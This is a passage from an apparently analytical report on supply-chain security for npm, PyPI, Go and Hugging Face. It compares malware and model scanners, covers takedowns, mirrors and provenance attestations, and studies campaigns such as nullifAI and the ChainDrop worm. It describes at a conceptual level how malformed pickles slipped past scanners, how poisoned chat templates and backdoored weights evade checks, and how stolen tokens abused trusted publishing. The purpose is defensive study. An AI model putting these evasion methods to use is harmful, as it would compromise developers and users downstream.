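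Some legitimate packages, such as security testing tools, resemble malware. Their maintainers must now declare this in the package's metadata, keep the declaration in every later version, include a file describing the purpose, and publish with two-factor authentication. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* points out that these rules are a way of managing false alarms. Attackers are unlikely to declare anything, so the burden falls on honest developers.

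OpenSourceMalware also doubts that people can still review the scanner's findings if a decision takes only five minutes, but that is just the usual delay, and npm can hold a suspicious package for longer. A stronger criticism is that GitHub's announcement gives neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how well the scan works. A short scan will probably also miss packages whose harmful part arrives in a later update or stays idle at first.

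In September, ITPro reports, the scan let through the four packages that reused the worm payload from May's @antv attack, although the payload's hash, a digital fingerprint that identifies an exact file, had been public for months. A scanner can catch such a file by comparing its hash with a list of known malicious hashes. Four packages are too few to establish the overall miss rate, but the scan missed these even though the payload was not cleverly disguised.

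### What scanners on Hugging Face inspect

Hugging Face was the only major hub with built-in scanners in 2025, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). It uses ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and PickleScan, which examines pickle files. It also displays scan results from partners such as Protect AI and JFrog.

PickleScan reads a pickle's instructions without executing them, lists the functions the file would import, and compares their names with lists of safe and dangerous functions. Hugging Face then labels the file "safe", "caution" or "unsafe" on the model's page. ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, also covers some other formats, including those of Keras and TensorFlow, but it too relies on lists of dangerous operations.

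A function's name is weak evidence that a model is malicious, because harmless models sometimes need unusual functions. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for recognising names in English text, with over a million downloads, that carried a warning about suspicious imports. To confirm it was harmless, the researchers had to go through the model's operations and then read the source code of the library that had produced it, which few users would do for every warning.

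Such warnings are common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. Of 8,859 pickle-based files with a scan result, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 caution and 21 unsafe, so users would see a warning on about one file in three. The researchers classified all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless.

### How accurate are model scanners?

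Three studies from 2026 tested some of the same scanners. Ali and Case ran four of them on the 41 malicious models they had found. Qin and colleagues used 706 harmless pickle-based files, most of which had no Hugging Face scan result. *Beyond F1* (2026) grouped its test files into families, 65 of them harmless.

| Scanner | Malicious models found (Ali and Case) | False positive rate on files it could scan (Qin and colleagues) | Harmless families wrongly flagged (*Beyond F1*) |
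|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 4% | None, but no verdict on 20 of 65 |
| PickleScan | 56% | 25% | No figure |
| Fickling | 80% | Nearly 100% | 50 of 65 |
| ModelAudit | 93% | No figure | 60 of 65 |

The scanners that found more malicious models also raised more false alarms, as Packj did on npm. Fickling flags anything that is not on its list of safe functions, so in Qin and colleagues' test it flagged most attacks but also nearly every harmless file.

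Both sets of harmless files were unusually difficult, so error rates on ordinary models are probably lower. Qin and colleagues mainly tested files that Hugging Face had not managed to scan, and 50 of the families in *Beyond F1* consisted of harmless files that used custom loading code.

A scanner can also appear accurate because it gives no verdict on hard cases. In *Beyond F1*, all of ModelScan's definite verdicts were correct, but it gave one for only 67 of the 135 labelled families. If a hub treats "no verdict" as "no problem found", an attacker can get past the scanner by uploading a file it can't read.

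Behavioural scanning looks more promising. Ali and Case's system, ModelShield, loads each model, runs it on a sample input and records the resulting system calls. Ordinary loading software also opens files and starts processes, so ModelShield traces each action to the model operation that caused it. Without that step, false alarms are a serious problem. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models flagged by Casey and colleagues' behavioural system were harmless.

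ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models in a test collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled. But with a sample this small, the actual false positive rate could be around 1%, which would mean about 1,050 false alarms among the 105,000 models from spring 2026. The system takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which is fast enough for a hub to use it widely. It does not detect code that stays idle during the test.

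Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, steps through a pickle's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then assesses how the file uses each function. It found all 92 malicious models in their benchmark, with a false positive rate of 0.7%. At that rate, it would raise about 67 false alarms among the 9,544 pickle-based files they identified in a year's popular new repositories, compared with the roughly 3,000 warnings Hugging Face displayed. Nobody else has yet tested DITTO, and its designers chose the attacks in the benchmark.

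### nullifAI and other ways past the scanners

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs disclosed two malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had not flagged. Each model's pickle was in an unusual type of archive and was damaged partway through. The damage interfered with the scan, but the malicious instructions came before the damaged part and ran before loading failed. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

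The weakness behind nullifAI was a difference between how the scanner read a file and how Python loaded it. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) searched systematically for such differences. It identified 22 ways machine-learning software loads pickles, and scanners completely missed 19 of them. It also collected 133 functions that an attacker could use in place of those on the scanners' lists, and up to 89% of these got past even the best scanner.

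These percentages describe attacks designed to succeed, so they do not predict how many real malicious models a scanner would miss. They do show that when a scanner's developers block one method, an attacker has many others. The attacker can also test a file against public scanners before uploading it.

### PickleBall's restrictions on loading

Users can limit what any file may do, so that they don't have to recognise malicious ones. PyTorch's weights-only mode does this with one fixed list of what is allowed, but Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickles contained a model the mode could not load. Some libraries turn the protection off so that their models will work.

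PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate list for each type of model:

1. It reads the source code of the library that produces the model and works out which types of object the model should contain.
2. From this it compiles two lists, one of the functions and types that a file may import and a shorter one of those it may call.
3. When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's normal unpickler and applies the lists.
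4. If the file imports something that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder. Loading continues, and stops with an error only if something tries to use the placeholder.

The final step lets some models load even if the library analysis missed a function, as long as they never need that function.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models in the researchers' test and correctly loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Scanners had already found most of the malicious models, but the researchers had designed two new ones to get past scanners. The perfect result is more convincing than it would be for a scanner, because PickleBall does not rely on recognising attacks. An attacker would have to do harm using only the functions that the model legitimately needs. This may be possible, but the researchers knew of no such attack.

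However, about one in five harmless models did not work. That false positive rate would be unworkable for a hub that deleted everything it flagged. A single user can accept it more easily, because they can choose another model or look for a safetensors version.

### Is the problem worse for models?

Prediction 4, that scanners miss altered attacks and that false alarms limit review, holds for code on model hubs. The fake Qwen2 models and nullifAI got past Hugging Face's scanners, and the scanners with the best recall flagged many harmless files.

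It is less clear that model scanners are worse at finding attacks. PickleScan found 56% of Ali and Case's malicious models, while GuardDog found 90% of the malicious npm packages in Guo and colleagues' test, but much of that npm malware was old and well known. Montaruli and colleagues' scanner, on its strict setting, found 43% of the malicious packages among new PyPI uploads, so PickleScan's 56% is not unusually low.

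False alarms are potentially a bigger burden on model hubs than on package registries. If new models are about one-sixth as likely to be malicious as new PyPI releases, the same false positive rate produces about six times as many false alarms for each real attack. But a hub can avoid many of these false alarms by scanning only the uploads that can run code. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based files in 9.3% of popular new repositories, and Siddiq and colleagues found custom Python code in 1.74% of all repositories on Hugging Face. If those shares also applied to the 105,000 uploads from spring 2026, only about 11,600 would need scanning. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the hub would get about 12 false alarms for 41 malicious models, instead of the 105 it would get from scanning every upload.

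The true number would be higher if pickles are more common among unpopular models, and the hub would still have to check configuration files and chat templates. Hubs share the weakness for malicious code but can work around it more easily, because package registries have no similar shortcut. The weakness is much worse for behaviour stored in the weights, because none of the scanners described here tests for it, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all.

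## How fast are malicious uploads removed, and what is left behind?

Registries often remove a malicious package within hours of a report, but months or years can pass before anyone notices it. Removal also deletes only the registry's copy. Model hubs seem to follow the same pattern, although few reports give exact times. Taking down a malicious model also does not remove the new models people have made from it.

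A malicious upload goes through three periods: from publication to discovery, from discovery to removal, and from removal to the last time somebody uses a copy. These can differ greatly in length, as in a PyPI case that Ohm and colleagues describe. In December 2018 an attacker published jeilyfish, which fetched a script for stealing login keys from Windows machines. Nobody noticed for almost a year. In late November 2019 a second package appeared, which had no malicious code of its own but referred to jeilyfish. Someone reported both packages on December 12, and PyPI deleted them the same day. How long people kept using copies they had already installed is unknown.

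### Early measurements

Ohm and colleagues measured the time from publication to the first public report for the 174 packages in their collection. The median was 67 days, but a few packages that went unreported for years raised the average to 209. A malicious version of rpc-websocket, an abandoned npm package that an attacker had taken over, went unreported the longest, at 1,216 days.

These figures measure disclosure, not removal, and they are probably too high for malicious packages in general. The researchers could study only packages whose code still existed somewhere, and a package that npm deleted within an hour had little time to reach a mirror or an archive. They recovered 90% of the known malicious packages from RubyGems but only 29% from npm. But the data also exclude undiscovered packages, some of which may be very old.

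In a 2023 study of 861 malicious packages on PyPI, Guo and colleagues compared the time from release to discovery with the time from discovery to the last recorded download. The time after discovery was longer for 622 packages, or 72%. Downloads continued for more than two months after discovery for 40% of the packages, while 28% had taken that long to discover. Two packages, libpeshka and djanga, still had downloads about 1,500 days after discovery.

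The period after discovery reflects both slow removal and continued use, so it can't show which was the bigger problem. It can also overstate the danger, since a single download by a researcher or automated system is enough to extend it. Most packages had few downloads in either period, but about 31% had more than 100 after discovery.

### Hours for axios, years for MALFEX

Among recent fast removals, that of the malicious axios versions in 2026 has the best-documented timeline. Users first reported the versions at about 02:00 UTC, and npm had stopped offering them by 03:29, according to rfxn's *axios npm supply chain attack*. They were available for two to three hours, so between half and three-quarters of that time may have come after the first report. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes a researcher who thinks a response within hours spared many websites in an npm hijack in September 2025.

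Removing one release quickly does less to stop a worm, because the worm keeps using stolen tokens to publish new ones. The second Shai-Hulud wave began on November 24, 2025, and the security company Checkmarx considered it contained only on December 2, after more than 24 hours without a new infection (*Shai-Hulud's Second Coming*, 2025). The attackers behind the @antv releases of May 2026 finished in an hour, less time than npm had taken to remove the malicious axios releases. Another attack followed on June 1, and Unit 42 counted at least 32 compromised packages in a namespace for Red Hat's cloud services.

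The MALFEX campaign, at the opposite extreme, began in August 2023 and seems to be the work of one person. By October 2026 its eight malicious npm packages had 40,767 downloads, according to The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026). On Windows machines, they installed remote-control software and programs that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. One package, function-flag, accounted for 37,419 of the downloads. Its author first published it in July 2024, and it was still available on October 7, 2026, the day of the report.

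Two other MALFEX packages were still online that day, and they show why partial removal can fail. One, function-color, contained no malware but installed function-flag as a dependency. The other, cdn-img-fetch, did the downloading for img-to-native, which npm had removed. Later that month, The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) linked another npm package to the campaign.

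npm's recent defences only partly address such old packages. The July 2026 scan covers only new versions, and the latest version of function-flag dates from August 2025. Blocking install scripts by default does help, because function-flag starts its malware from one, but only for people who use the new client and don't approve the script.

Most removal times fall between those of axios and MALFEX. Datadog Security Labs followed a campaign whose packages stayed on npm for about two weeks. heise online's *Infostealer for Windows, macOS and Linux found in ten packages on npm* describes packages available from early July until at least October 28.

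| Malicious packages | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| axios, two versions | Two to three hours | 1 to 1.5 million at the package's usual rate |
| Campaign tracked by Datadog Security Labs | About two weeks | At least 2,240 |
| Ten password stealers reported by heise online | Nearly four months or more | 9,900 |
| function-flag | More than two years | 37,419 |

The number of downloads depends on the download rate as well as the time available:

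downloads = downloads per hour × hours available

At its usual rate, axios gets as many downloads in about five minutes as all the MALFEX packages got in three years. The axios figure is an estimate, but the gap is too large for that to matter. A registry that wants to protect as many users as possible should therefore prioritize removing malware from a popular package an hour sooner over removing it from an obscure one a month sooner. Popular packages also have many people watching them, which probably explains much of the difference in discovery time.

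### Copies on PyPI mirrors

Many universities and companies run mirrors, which are copies of a registry that give nearby users faster downloads. Mirrors regularly fetch new packages from PyPI, but Guo and colleagues explain that some do not copy deletions. These mirrors can continue to offer a package after PyPI removes it.

In 2023, researchers found 1,661 of 2,035 malicious packages, or 82%, on the mirror at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tencent's mirror had 67%. These shares are inflated because the researchers had recovered many of the packages from those same mirrors. But they also searched Alibaba's mirror and found only five, so a large mirror can evidently stay almost clean.

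In the PyGuard study, Guo and colleagues report newer figures of more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI's mirrors, with over 200,000 downloads. The counts for the six mirrors they list add up to 4,520, so the total appears to count a package again for each mirror that holds it. The largest single count was 1,225, on Tencent's mirror, so the number of different packages could be anywhere from 1,225 to about 4,500. The lower end seems more likely because mirrors copy the same registry.

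Tsinghua and Tencent removed the packages separately from PyPI, and only because the researchers had looked for them and reported them.

### Modules that outlived their GitHub repositories

Google runs a proxy that keeps copies of modules, the Go programming language's equivalent of packages, by design. Developers publish modules in ordinary code repositories on sites such as GitHub, but Go's installer normally fetches them through the proxy. Once the proxy has saved a version, it can keep serving it unchanged, even if the original repository disappears. This lets developers rebuild old software exactly as it was, but it can also keep malicious modules available.

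In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) tested how often this happens by studying a 2025 campaign in which attackers copied legitimate modules to their own accounts and added code that ran on import. They found 2,113 malicious repositories by searching GitHub and following the fake accounts that had "starred" the copies. They then scanned modules listed in the proxy's public index and found 2,289 malicious versions. Only 390 modules were in both sets.

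Of those 390, 74 were already gone from GitHub in June 2025. Google's proxy still supplied all 74 when the researchers requested them in July. The sample is small, but with no failures in 74 attempts, the true share still available there is probably above 95%.

The study's more prominent figure, 99.4%, comes from a larger group of 1,586 versions whose repositories were missing from GitHub when the researchers checked in August. The proxy had supplied 1,577 of them in July, when some of the repositories may still have been online. The figure therefore shows that nearly all these modules had reached the proxy, but not that they were still there after GitHub or the attackers removed the originals. The 74 are better evidence that modules remain on the proxy after removal.

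Removing a repository from GitHub also makes the remaining copies harder to find. By August, 1,472 of the 2,289 versions had no visible repository and also did not appear in the researchers' manual search. Anyone working only from GitHub would not have known to ask Google to remove them. After Bae and Yagemann reported their results, GitHub took down 684 repositories that were still online, and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions. The study did not measure how many people had installed any of them.

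### Quarantine, placeholders and advisories

A registry may not want to delete a reported package immediately, since the report could be wrong. PyPI can instead quarantine a project, which stops people installing it while an administrator investigates. If the project is harmless, the administrator can restore it. Similarly, npm can hold a suspicious new version before anyone can install it. Hugging Face can disable a repository, but people can still download a file after its scanners issue a warning.

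After removing a malicious package, npm often publishes an empty placeholder under the same name. This prevents another attacker from registering the name, and anyone who still installs the package gets nothing harmful. Placeholders also distort download counts. Datadog Security Labs notes that some of the downloads in the campaign it reported came after npm had published the placeholders.

Unit 42's tests with abandoned names showed that Hugging Face does not give names the same protection when an owner deletes an account. The owners had closed those accounts themselves, so the tests do not show whether an attacker could reuse a name that Hugging Face had banned.

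Quarantining a package or replacing it with a placeholder doesn't notify people who have already installed it. Public malware advisories are meant to do that. Each advisory identifies a malicious package and its affected versions in a standard format, so that software can check a project's dependencies against it. OffSeq's *Malicious code in n8n-nodes-moonlet-helpers (npm)* (2026) reproduces a typical advisory, numbered MAL-2026-17176. If the numbering is consecutive, there were more than 17,000 advisories for 2026 by late September.

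eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that some of the MALFEX packages had no advisory, so a company that relied on advisories could have had one of those packages installed without any warning.

Models do not seem to have an equivalent public system. OSV, the database that lists the LightGlue bug, covers the software that loads models, not the malicious models themselves. The security database that Nguyen and colleagues used flags individual Hugging Face models, but not only malicious ones, and a user would have to look the model up. Nothing prevents a proper advisory for models. It would need to give the repository's name and the affected revisions, and preferably the hashes of the harmful files, so that users could also recognise copies under other names.

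### Release cooldowns

A release cooldown is a setting that makes an installer ignore any version younger than a chosen age. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own client, added one in 2025. A developer with a one-day cooldown would not have received the malicious axios versions, because npm removed them within hours.

A seven-day cooldown would have been too short for the packages that stayed on npm for two weeks. A two-month cooldown would have been too short for 28% of the malicious packages in Guo and colleagues' 2023 study, and for function-flag, whose last version was 14 months old when the report appeared. Cooldowns therefore work best against hijacks of popular packages, which are found quickly and threaten the most users.

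Waiting also delays security fixes, so a developer needs a way to make exceptions. If everyone waited, some attacks would still be noticed, because security companies scan new releases without waiting for a victim. But detection also depends partly on users, who were the first to report the axios attack.

Hugging Face's standard download software has no widely used equivalent of the cooldowns that delay installing new package versions. A cooldown for models would have to start from the latest change, not from the repository's creation. Mir2k added its malicious chat templates four days after publishing its models, so a three-day wait from the creation date would have let the poisoned version through.

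### Takedowns on Hugging Face

The table covers the main malicious-model campaigns of 2026. "Not reported" means the published accounts give no figure. Copies may exist even where the table lists none.

| Campaign | Upload | Discovery | Removal | Downloads | Surviving copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model with a reverse shell | March | About three days later | Not reported | 108 | Not reported |
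| Fake Privacy Filter | May | May | Not reported | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | Not reported |
| Fake Qwen2 models with a cryptocurrency miner | From September | By the end of October | Main repository blocked by the end of October | More than 32,000 | One under another account at the end of October |
| Fake Llama and Mistral models made by the ARTEX agent | November 24 | Same day | Same day | Not reported | Not reported |
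| Poisoned GGUF models found by Düzgün | Mir2k's on November 22, with malicious templates from November 26 | November 26 | Probably on or after November 27 | 2,428 | Not reported |

Some accounts of the last campaign describe the five models as online on November 27 and others describe them as disabled, probably because they refer to different times. Düzgün's scan covered public repositories and the download count dates from November 27, so the models were most likely still available for at least part of that day. Someone who checked later could have found them disabled, but the exact time of removal is uncertain.

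Where the dates are known, discovery took days at most, compared with a median of 67 days for packages. This doesn't show that hubs find malicious models faster, because security companies tend to publicise fresh attacks, and several of these campaigns attracted attention through their own mistakes or sudden popularity. Zhao and colleagues' systematic scan in 2024 found malicious uploads dating back to March 2022, so some may have been online for about two years. However, their copy of the hub came partly from a mirror and could have included models that Hugging Face had already deleted.

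The lack of known copies is even less informative, because nobody has searched the mirrors of model hubs as Guo and colleagues searched those of PyPI. The same problem could arise, since OpenCSG copies models from other hubs and companies such as Ant Group keep their own mirrors. Downloaded models also stay on users' disks, where programs can still load them after the hub has removed the originals.

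### Can a hub recall derived models?

People often make new models by fine-tuning existing ones (training them further), merging them or quantizing them. The new model is called a derived model, and the model it came from is its base. A derived model can also be the base for other models, which produces a family tree.

If npm removes a malicious dependency, new installations stop receiving it. A derived model, however, usually has its own copy of the base model's weights. That copy protects the derived model if an attacker poisons the base later, but if the base was already poisoned when it was copied, removing the base leaves its derived models online and working.

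Packages occasionally have the same problem. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, one npm package appeared a day after the public warning about eslint-scope but was still infected, because its developers had repackaged the compromised code. Such repackaging is unusual for packages, but it is how people normally reuse each other's models.

Whether a derived model inherits harmful content depends on where that content was in the original. Malicious code in a pickle file usually disappears because the training software writes the new weights to a new file. A malicious chat template is more likely to survive because the software normally saves it with the tokenizer. Harmful behaviour in the weights may also persist, depending on how much later training changes it.

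In two common arrangements, a derived model still depends on the base model's repository. An adapter is a small file that stores only the changes made by fine-tuning, so the loading software has to fetch the base as well. Some derived models also load their custom Python code from the base's repository. Either way, a later change to the base can reach people who use the derived model, much as with a package dependency. Removing the base will stop new users from loading the derived model, which at least makes the problem visible.

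For everything else, the hub would have to find the derived models before it could carry out a recall. On npm this is easy, because a package can't install its dependencies without listing them. On Hugging Face, the hub would have to rely on the same voluntary labels that Nguyen and colleagues used. They found 419 retrained descendants, about one for every 40 flagged models. Such a search misses any descendant whose publisher didn't name the base model, and any model that a company derived privately.

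Even with a complete family tree, the hub would have to decide what to do with the descendants of a poisoned base, since some would be harmful and others harmless. A reasonable first step would be to put a warning on each descendant's page and notify its publisher. None of the accounts of the 2026 campaigns describes Hugging Face doing this.

### Pinning a model to one revision

Each published version number of an npm package permanently identifies the same files, whereas a model's files can change under the same name, and most users receive the latest ones.

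However, Hugging Face keeps a history. Each change creates a new revision, identified by a long code called a commit hash. A user who specifies this hash with the repository's name pins the model and receives the same files every time. The user needs to give the full hash rather than a branch or tag, because the repository's owner can make a branch or tag point to different files. If the model's Python code is in another repository, the user has to pin that separately.

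Suppose a company checks a model on Monday and pins the revision it checked. If an attacker steals the publisher's token on Tuesday and replaces the chat template, the company's servers will still load Monday's version. If the publisher's account disappears and an attacker recreates the model under the old name, the new repository will not contain the pinned revision, so the download will fail instead of delivering the attacker's files.

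Pinning doesn't protect users if the revision they choose is already malicious. Someone who had pinned one of Mir2k's models on November 24 would have avoided the malicious template, but would still have downloaded the Windows program hidden in the file. Pinning can also keep users on a bad version, because they don't receive the publisher's correction. Package users can learn from an advisory that they should move to a newer version, but model users have to find out some other way because models have no advisories.

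### How well does the fifth prediction hold?

Every hub campaign in the table with a known discoverer fits the first half of prediction 5, that removal depends on outside reports. Pluto Security, HiddenLayer, JFrog and Düzgün all work outside Hugging Face. The same was true of MALFEX and of the 219 packages that PyGuard found on PyPI. But the evidence is one-sided, because a hub can remove a model after its own checks without publishing anything. Outside reports clearly matter, but their share of all removals is unknown.

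It is well established that copies of malicious packages can remain available after removal. Malicious files stayed on PyPI's mirrors, and Google's proxy supplied all 74 Go modules that had vanished from GitHub. The only documented case on model hubs is the fake Qwen2 repository that survived under another account, but there are good reasons to expect more. Derived models could make the problem worse than it is for packages, because their file hashes differ from the original's and a search for exact copies would miss them. How much worse depends mainly on how often a harmful behaviour survives the changes that produce a derived model.

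## What do signatures and provenance attestations prove about a package, and about weights?

A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since a particular person or program signed it. A provenance attestation adds a record of the source code and build process behind the file. Neither shows that the file is harmless. In August 2026 an attacker released malicious versions of some of npm's most downloaded packages with genuine attestations. Some publishers have begun to sign models too, which protects the files from tampering after release. But a signature reveals little about how a model came to behave as it does, because outsiders can rarely repeat the training.

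### From a signature to a build record

To sign a file, a publisher first computes its hash, which changes completely if even one byte of the file changes. The publisher then signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result:

signature = Sign(private key, H(file))

valid or invalid = Verify(public key, H(file), signature)

*Sentry* (2025) describes the same steps for a model or a dataset. A successful check proves that the file is identical to the one the key's holder signed. The user still has to know whose key it is and trust that nobody has stolen it.

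Some registries also sign uploads with their own key, and npm does this for every release. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that this signature shows only that the file matches what somebody uploaded. It can reveal that a mirror has altered a package, but a release published with a stolen token gets the same signature as a legitimate one. A signature from the Linux distribution Debian proves more, because Debian's own machines build each package from source code that a vetted packager uploaded.

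Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult, so several registries now support Sigstore, a signing service that doesn't need a long-lived key. In an automated build it works like this:

1. The build software creates a new pair of keys for a single signature.
2. It proves its identity to Sigstore with a short-lived token from the service running the build, such as GitHub.
3. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that identity, which consists of the code repository, the workflow file (the script that runs the build) and the branch or tag.
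4. The software signs the file's hash.
5. It adds the signature and certificate to a public log, where anyone can see them.

A successful check proves that someone who controlled the named workflow signed this exact file while the certificate was valid. Maintainers can also search the log for signatures they did not make.

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity to control who may upload. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When the workflow runs, it presents a short-lived token with these details, and the registry accepts the upload only if they match. *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (2026) proposed this for Swift, and npm and PyPI already have it. The check shows that the upload came from the registered workflow, and it removes the need for a permanent publishing token that could be stolen.

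Even this check can depend on a name that passes to a new owner. Nesbitt reports that npm's settings identified a repository by its name rather than its permanent ID, a weakness similar to the one in Hugging Face's abandoned account names. Since October 2026, npm has cancelled any such setting that nobody validates within 48 hours.

A provenance attestation is a signed statement about how a package was built. The usual format comes from SLSA, a framework for build security, and records the package's hash, the source repository, the exact commit (saved version of the code) and the build workflow. A successful check shows that the named workflow issued a statement listing this file as its output from that commit. PyPI's attestations record only which trusted publisher uploaded the file.

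The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision, showed that a malicious release can have valid attestations. According to Nesbitt, the first malicious releases had them because they came out of the project's own workflow. The attacker uploaded a later batch with a leaked token. That batch had no attestations, so investigators could tell how each release had reached PyPI.

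### How many packages have this evidence?

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) measured the quantity and quality of signatures. It predates PyPI's general release of attestations in November 2024, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 815 packages on five registries in September 2026. On npm, 43% had at least one release with provenance, and on PyPI, 40% had at least one with an attestation. On Maven Central, 99% had a traditional signature because the registry requires one, but hardly any had a Sigstore signature. The sample included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, so the shares among all packages, many of them dormant, are probably lower.

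Evidence protects users only if somebody checks it, and much of the checking is optional. The RubyGems client checks the registry's older signatures only when the user asks it to. pnpm has been able to check npm packages' publishing evidence since November 2025, but the check is off by default. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with it turned on.

### Replaying twelve attacks with stolen credentials

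pnpm's check looks for a release with weaker evidence than earlier ones. Give each release a score e of 2 if it came from a trusted publisher, 1 if it has only provenance, and 0 if it has neither. In the version Santos-Grueiro mainly tested, pnpm refuses a release v if

e(v) < the highest e(u) of any release u that came before v

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen tokens or accounts to publish 41 malicious releases. A check for the loss of provenance or a trusted publisher that earlier releases had would have refused 17 of the 41, in five of the attacks. In the other seven attacks, the packages had neither before the attack, so the check would have had no loss to detect.

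In pnpm, the check compares a release with the package's whole history. If it used only the previous release, it would have refused just five of the 41, because a malicious release without evidence would pass if the one before it also had none.

pnpm's check also blocks legitimate software. With it on, 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones would not install. A single release of semver, a library for comparing version numbers, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. In June 2023 semver's maintainers fixed a vulnerability in version 7 and published the fix with provenance. A month later they added the fix to version 6 by hand and published it without provenance. pnpm therefore flags this security fix as a possible takeover, and 994 of the repositories that use the check have made an exception for it.

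pnpm could reduce these failures by comparing releases only within the same major version, but that would also let through one of the malicious axios releases. The maintainers had published axios 0.30.3 without provenance, and the attacker published 0.30.4 the same way from the same account. The only difference Santos-Grueiro found in the publishing records was the account's email address, which the attacker had changed.

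| Defence | Malicious releases stopped, out of 41 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm's check | 17 | 1.6% of popular and 7.6% of recently updated packages fail to install |
| The same check within each major version | 14 | At least 0.2% and 3.1% fail |
| Alert when the full signing identity changes | 0 | Alerts on 75.8% of packages with two or more Sigstore-signed releases |
| Registry refuses uploads made with tokens | 20 | Maintainers must publish another way |
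| One-day cooldown | 36 | Every update waits a day |
| Seven-day cooldown | 40 | Every update waits a week |

The alert on signing identities performs so badly because the identity includes the branch or tag, which often changes with each release. Ignoring the branch or tag cuts the share of packages with alerts to 13.9%. But the alert still would not have caught any of these attacks, because none of the reconstructed malicious releases had a Sigstore signature to compare.

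Even 17 may be too high, because Santos-Grueiro estimates that attackers with the same access could have got 15 of those releases past pnpm by adding evidence. The check tests whether provenance exists, but not whether it comes from the project's own repository. A wider count also suggests that the check would often lack the earlier evidence it needs. Of 1,654 established npm packages that attackers compromised between April 2023 and September 2026, only 17.5% had any. A few large campaigns dominate that figure, and the plausible range is 6.5% to 43.9%.

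Waiting works better in this sample because the malicious releases stayed online for a median of only 3.1 hours. pnpm's check would have refused all five that a one-day cooldown missed, so using both would have stopped all 41. But the study had to infer that those five lacked provenance, so the combined result is less certain.

### ChainDrop's genuine attestations

ChainDrop began with releases that pnpm's check was not designed to catch. On August 4, 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains keyv, a storage library with about 154 million downloads a week. Likhith (2026) reconstructed the attack for the security company StepSecurity in *ChainDrop npm Worm*.

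At 09:02 UTC the attacker added malicious files to keyv's source code, with an install script to run them. The commit looked like ordinary preparation for a new version and included a test that made the script seem intentional. The attacker also changed a release setting so that npm would offer the new version by default, and removed the test 21 minutes later.

At 09:35 the project's normal release workflow built keyv 6.0.0 and published it on npm through trusted publishing. Its SLSA attestation was valid and accurately recorded Wray's repository, the usual workflow and the commit the attacker had chosen. The attacker then did the same in two more of Wray's repositories. By 10:28 there were 11 malicious packages, including flat-cache and file-entry-cache, each with almost 150 million downloads a week.

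Like the Shai-Hulud worms, ChainDrop then used stolen npm tokens to infect other people's packages. The first of these infections appeared at 09:38, three minutes after keyv 6.0.0. By 13:20 the worm had published 2,201 malicious versions of 433 more packages, at about ten a minute. Many of the packages came from companies such as ServiceTitan and Qlik. That brought the total to 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. Two days later, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gave a lower figure of over 1,300 releases.

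Likhith confirmed valid provenance only for the 11 packages from Wray's projects. They made up 0.5% of the malicious releases but together had about 515 million downloads a week, which would account for most of the two billion monthly installs Muncaster reports for the whole campaign. These counts overlap, but the releases with valid provenance still had by far the largest potential reach.

The first public warning came at 10:17, and npm began removing packages at 10:39. It withdrew keyv 6.0.0 at about 11:15, an hour and 40 minutes after its release. By 18:10 users were getting safe versions of all 11 packages, so a one-day cooldown would have protected them from the malicious releases. npm 12 would also have blocked the install script unless a project had approved it. But the attacker had planted other files in keyv's repository that could start the malware when a developer opened the code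 in an editor or an AI coding tool. npm's scan of new releases, announced a week before the attack, did not prevent the outbreak.

The attestation still helped investigators trace the malicious release to the exact commit behind it. Unit 42 found code in the worm that could have made this tracing unreliable, though it did not see the code run. Inside the release workflow of the opensearch-js project, the code would alter the finished package and then use the workflow's identity to sign a genuine attestation for the altered version. Someone who followed that attestation back to the source might not find the change.

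Other attackers have published through a project's own release process. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September campaign involving a compromised npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance. In the npm advisories Santos-Grueiro studied, attackers used projects' trusted publishers to release 119 malicious versions of 46 packages, and pnpm's check would have flagged none of them.

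### Staged publishing adds a person

An automated workflow can't tell whether the maintainer or an intruder started it. npm's staged publishing deals with this by requiring a person to approve each release. GitHub introduced it in May 2026 after the earlier worms, so it was already available when ChainDrop struck, but maintainers have to choose to use it. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* describes the process:

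1. The workflow uploads the finished package to a waiting area, from which ordinary users cannot install it.
2. A maintainer inspects it on npm's website or from the command line.
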